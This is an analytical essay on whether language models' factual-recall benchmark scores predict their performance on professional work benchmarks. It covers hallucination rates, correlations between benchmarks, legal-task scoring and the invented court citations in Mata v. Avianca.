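Fan and colleagues say much of this happened because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models could see that a paper existed, and perhaps read a summary, but couldn't check the details. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages, which are easy to open, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. GPT-5.2 may therefore have done worse partly because it chose sources that a researcher would prefer.

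A tool that opens PDFs would fix part of this without giving the model any new knowledge, so HalluHard's high error rates are weak evidence that models need to memorise more facts. Memory may even have contributed to the errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn paper titles because many pages repeat them, but seldom learn the details, which appear only in the full text. Such a model can name a real paper and make up its findings, which is harder to catch than an invented title.

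The hallucination rates overstate how often the models' claims were false, especially without search. If a model states a true fact but cites the wrong source for it, the claim counts as a hallucination. That standard is right for a lawyer who has to cite the case, but too strict for someone who only wants the fact. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

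In the fields that need citations, models also made more errors in later replies of a conversation, and they repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first reply. Once a mistake is in the conversation, the model tends to treat it as established. A model that answers the first question from memory and searches only later may therefore still repeat its early errors.

HalluHard doesn't show whether a small model with search could match a large one on this kind of work, because Fan and colleagues tested search on only two models, both among the strongest of late 2025. Without search, the smaller models did worse. GPT-5 nano's average hallucination rate was 85.1%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, both without thinking. *Chinese SimpleQA* suggests that search would shrink such a gap, but its answers are short facts, and copying a date from a page is much easier than summarising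 a medical guideline correctly.

### Vague requests and conflicting pages

Jackson and colleagues' argument about queries is about requests whose subject is unclear, like the question about MCP. Short-answer tests deliberately exclude such requests. *Chinese SimpleQA* requires each question to have a single, definite answer, and Cheng and colleagues used an automatic check to discard some search questions that didn't make sense on their own. To answer one FACTS question, a model has to find when the European Medicines Agency gave a certain status to the drug with DrugBank number DB11978. It can type that number into a search engine without knowing anything about medicine.

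The questions with descriptions in place of names come a little closer. A model that doesn't know who Yoko Ono married needs an extra search, but it can look him up because the question mentions a spouse. Someone who asks for a letter about an old accident, however, may not mention that there is a deadline to look up. The small gaps between large and small models on these tests show that models need few stored facts to search well when the question specifies what to look for. They don't refute the argument about queries.

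The tests also provide little evidence on whether background knowledge helps a model reject a false page. *Chinese SimpleQA* excludes questions if search results contradicted the answer. For the FACTS search questions, Cheng and colleagues required three people to agree that each answer was correct and the only possible one. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but they remove many of the cases in which a model would have to choose between a good source and a bad one.

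Researchers could test these skills separately by splitting the work between two models. A small model would write the queries and a large one would read the results, and then they would swap roles. If answers got worse whenever the small model wrote the queries, its weakness would be in searching rather than reading. Adding a few false pages to the results would show which model was easier to mislead. Neither experiment would separate knowledge from reasoning, because a large model usually has more of both. To separate them, researchers could train a copy of one model on extra facts about a single field, give the original and the copy the same search tool, and compare how they handle vague requests from that field.

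## Whether recall scores predict performance on real work

A grader can compare a model's answer to a benchmark question with a reference, even when the model has a search tool. Paid work more often produces a spreadsheet, a contract or a slide deck, and finding facts is only part of making one. If stored knowledge makes models useful, as Jackson and colleagues argue, models with better recall should be better at this work.

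Recall scores can correlate with performance on real work just because the models differ in age or size. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost everything, and large models tend both to recall more and to reason better. Suppose five old and five new models take a recall test and a work test, and every new model beats every old one on both. Even if the two scores are uncorrelated within each generation, the rank correlation across all ten models is 0.76, entirely because of age.

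The best test of whether recall scores predict performance on real work is to compare models of similar release date and size. If the models that recall more facts also complete more tasks with the tools people normally have, a buyer can learn something from a recall score that they couldn't learn from the release date.

### Correlations between benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of well-known benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Its write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and swaps the 0.79 and 0.68 in one passage.) A model's score on one test is therefore a fair guide to its rank on another, even in an unrelated subject.

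Epoch AI warns that including old models inflates the correlations between benchmarks. METR's Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks it compares, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may well disagree over such a short period. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

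Epoch AI sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for recall, so its medians can't show whether a test such as SimpleQA Verified follows the general pattern. Li found that recall of rare facts did not improve among models of the same size while other scores rose, which suggests that recall tests may follow the pattern less closely.

Even a high correlation between recall and work would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI combines its benchmarks into a single score for general ability, and individual benchmarks correlate with that score at a median of 0.90. If a recall test and a work test each had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about

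0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

A correlation of 0.73 between recall and work would be lower than 0.90, so it wouldn't show that knowing facts helps anyone do the work. The 0.90 figure is somewhat too high for this comparison because Epoch AI calculates the combined score from the same benchmarks.

### One large factor and one small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' scores on many benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about half. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, so it seems to reflect general ability. None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights is a test of obscure facts.

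The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they do well at office tasks and computer use but relatively badly at video and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's models scored highest, which is why the component was nicknamed "Claudiness".

This small component matters here because it concerns work-like tasks that general ability doesn't fully predict. A recall score would be valuable if it predicted the differences that general ability misses, but two models from 2024 suggest it doesn't. GPT-4o got more SimpleQA questions right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the top of the second component and GPT-4o is near the bottom. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o's position may be partly due to its strength at video. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar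 cases, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. One underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may be working on everything at once because customers want it all. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the customer-demand explanation. If that explanation is right, recall and performance on real work could rise together for years without either improving the other, and a developer that trained specifically for recall would raise its model's score without making the model better at work.

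### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combined ten other tests when AA-Omniscience launched, allows a more direct comparison with recall. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did badly on the index but well on AA-Omniscience, where it beat Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both were more capable overall.

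They conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict factual reliability. However, they compared the index with the net score, which depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on what it knows. They attribute the poor results of MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b to high hallucination rates, and they class Llama 3.1 405B among the models that know less but make up for it by being cautious. The divergence is therefore better evidence that general ability is separate from caution than that it is separate from recall.

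The comparison has since become harder to make because Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the index in January 2026. Since September, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has counted for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. The October revision, version 5.0, kept those weights. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, half of which test knowledge. Models answer them without tools.

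Some correlation between recall and the index is therefore built in. If the rest of the index had nothing to do with recall and varied just as much between models, a weight of 10% would produce a correlation of

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.11.

If accuracy varied three times as much as the rest of the index, the correlation would be 0.32. So the overlap can't explain a very strong correlation, but it could make unrelated scores look weakly correlated. Subtracting the AA-Omniscience points from the index before making the comparison avoids this problem.

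The weights also affect which models score well. Based on the version 1.1 results, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 index points from AA-Omniscience and Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. A model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would get 5 points, a quarter of the total of 20 that Artificial Analysis gave the small model Inkling 2 Mini in November.

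Sebastian Raschka, who lists the index in an online gallery of model designs, cautions that you can't tell from a gap between two scores which design choice caused it. Training data, tools and thinking time all affect the result. The same caution applies to a gap in recall scores.

### Recall and work among recent models

GDPval-AA is closer to real work than most tests in the index. One of its 220 tasks is an audio technician's job: drawing a stage plan for a touring band that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The instructions detail each musician's needs, so the task requires hardly any recall. Paired comparisons of models' work produce an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

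AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). The model works offline, so it has to find facts in those files or remember them. The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

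The table compares the leaders in recall with the leaders in GDPval-AA during 2026.

| Month | Highest AA-Omniscience accuracy | Highest GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The same model led both GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience in three of the five months, far more often than chance would produce among dozens of models. But the matches come from launch reports about new flagship models. Artificial Analysis (2026) also put GPT-5.5 first on the whole Intelligence Index, so its lead on both benchmarks may be weak evidence about recall in particular. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in January GPT-5.2 led GDPval-AA, while Gemini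 3 Pro had the best net score on AA-Omniscience.

Anthropic's three summer models make a better comparison because they came out within three months of each other. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Opus 5 more than 100 points above Fable 5 on GDPval-AA and 146 points above it on AA-Briefcase, even though Fable 5 held the record for recall. Safety filters slightly complicate Fable 5's scores by passing some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions and 2% of GDPval-AA tasks. Those shares are too small to explain such large gaps on the work benchmarks.

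In September, Fable 5.1 scored less than two points higher than Fable 5 on factual recall. Artificial Analysis found that its GDPval-AA rating was 130 points higher, enough to win about 68% of comparisons with Fable 5. The small gain in recall can hardly explain that difference. Fable 5.1 also recalled more facts than Opus 5, but the two were practically level on both work tests. Fable 5.1 did better on analysis, while Opus 5's documents looked more professional.

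Three newer models, all released in September or October 2026, are both among the leaders on AA-Omniscience version 1.1 and in the top 15 on GDPval-AA. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis, including its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Carbon's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Recall accuracy | Net score | GDPval-AA | AA-Briefcase |
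|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | At most 66% | 48 | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 1,767 | 1,669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | 54 | 1,733 | Outside the top 15 |

Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation, but neither recall measure, accuracy or net score, ranks them in the same order as GDPval-AA. Carbon makes by far the fewest errors on AA-Omniscience but has the lowest GDPval-AA rating, though its margin of error overlaps with Fable 5.1's. Opus 5.5 is rated clearly above both but leads on neither recall measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which comes first on AA-Briefcase, is not among the top three on either recall measure.

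Work scores can also change a lot while a model's stored knowledge stays the same. Users can choose how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into a task, and its AA-Briefcase rating rises from 1,681 at the "high" setting to 1,796 at the maximum. The weights are identical, so the extra 115 points come from using them for longer. Thinking also improves recall, so some of the gain may come from facts the model wouldn't otherwise have retrieved. But most of a long business task is reading files, calculating and writing, which also benefit from more time.

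### Do work tests agree with each other?

A recall test is unlikely to predict performance on real work better than another work test does. The table lists the nine models in the top 15 on both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, each at its highest setting.

| Model | GDPval-AA | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | 1,672 |
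| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | 1,811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | 1,781 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1,809 | 1,685 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,770 | 1,659 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,767 | 1,669 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,730 | 1,653 |

The rank correlation calculated from these ratings is 0.75. It is uncertain because it covers only nine models, and leaving out models that do well on only one test probably affects it. The two tests are also similar, since both ask for professional documents and use the same three models to judge which of two documents is better.

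The rankings match much less closely on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey. OpenAI models take the top three places, but none of those three is in the top 15 on GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15.0% on Harvey LAB-AA, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%.

Fable 5.2 does much better on the other two tests, ranking sixth on GDPval-AA and third on AA-Briefcase. Someone who chose between the two models by recall score would therefore choose the wrong one for at least some kinds of work, whichever model recalls more facts.

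Good work also depends on skills that a closed-book test doesn't measure. A model could answer every question in AA-Omniscience correctly and still submit a first draft of a report without improving it, or leave the most important finding until the last page.

The conflicting results cast doubt on treating "real work" as a single quality that a recall score could predict. A law firm and a business consultancy could reasonably choose different models.

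### How work tests treat factual errors

Part of the disagreement comes from how severely each test treats mistakes. On Harvey LAB-AA, a model reads case documents and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a memo or a deposition summary. Three judges check it against typically about 55 requirements. A task counts as passed only to the extent that the judges find every requirement met, and a single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance reduces its score to zero.

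The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| Model | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
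| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most requirements but ranks tenth on the leaderboard because it produced about 200 serious hallucinations over 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law. Harvey's studies of legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred, so the harsh scoring has a basis in what lawyers value. The scoring also fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that reliability deserves more weight than it usually gets.

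Slight evidence suggests that AA-Omniscience can predict this kind of error. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, and it has one of the lowest hallucination counts on Harvey LAB-AA. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but guessed much more, and its successor, Fable 5.2, makes about 25 times as many material hallucinations as GPT-6 Astra on Harvey LAB-AA. But two model families are too few to establish a pattern, and the tests measure different things. Harvey LAB-AA checks for claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, which a model can avoid by reading carefully even if it knows little law.

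A fairer test would compare recall scores with performance on work in the same field. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so an overall score may not show a law firm which model is strongest in law. Scores on the benchmark's legal questions might predict performance on legal work better than overall scores do.

Factual errors are less likely to lower scores on the other work tests, so these tests may undervalue recall. GDPval-AA's judges receive the task, its reference files and the two submissions. If a report includes a false statement about the outside world that the files don't contradict, the model will probably lose points only if the judge recognizes the error. On AA-Briefcase, the judge can't see the cited sources, so it is instructed to check whether citations are present, specific and well formed, not whether the sources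 support them. Some requirements include the right figure or conclusion, so many errors will still lose points, but a fabricated claim with a well-formed citation could pass.

The weak match between recall scores and work ratings may mean that recall contributes little to good work, or that the judges overlook some of the errors that better recall would prevent. An employer who relied on a report they had rated would eventually discover those errors.

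### Invented court citations

Legal filings are the best-known example of convincing errors that later caused harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers said he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, but it had generated its answers without looking anything up, as models do on closed-book tests.

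Most published court decisions are long-tail facts. A model's training data may include thousands of them only once or twice each, which is enough for it to learn that a citation has two names, a volume number, a court and a year. When the model can't recall a real case, it can therefore invent a citation that looks real. An invented citation can lead to a fine and damage the client's case, which is far worse than losing the few minutes of research that a correct one saves. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, a model should give a citation from memory only when it is at least 98% likely to be correct.

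The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-invented material, which listed several hundred by late 2025. It shows that lawyers and people representing themselves kept making this mistake long after *Mata* made headlines. Researchers can't use it to estimate how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI or how many inventions courts have missed. The count could rise because more people use AI or because judges become more suspicious, even if the models are improving.

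Better recall would prevent some of these errors, but some cases will always be too obscure for the model to have learned. Declining to cite cases from memory would prevent more, though Naboulsi's experiments suggest that models rarely decline when explicitly asked for citations, even if they could. Looking up each case would be most reliable, although Fan and colleagues found that models with search still misdescribe real sources.

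Harvey LAB-AA seems to be of limited use for comparing these remedies, because Artificial Analysis checks for hallucinations only in the facts of the matter, not in citations to case law and statutes. The models work without internet access, so most have to recall any precedent that isn't in the case documents. A memo that relied on an invented precedent could still pass the check.
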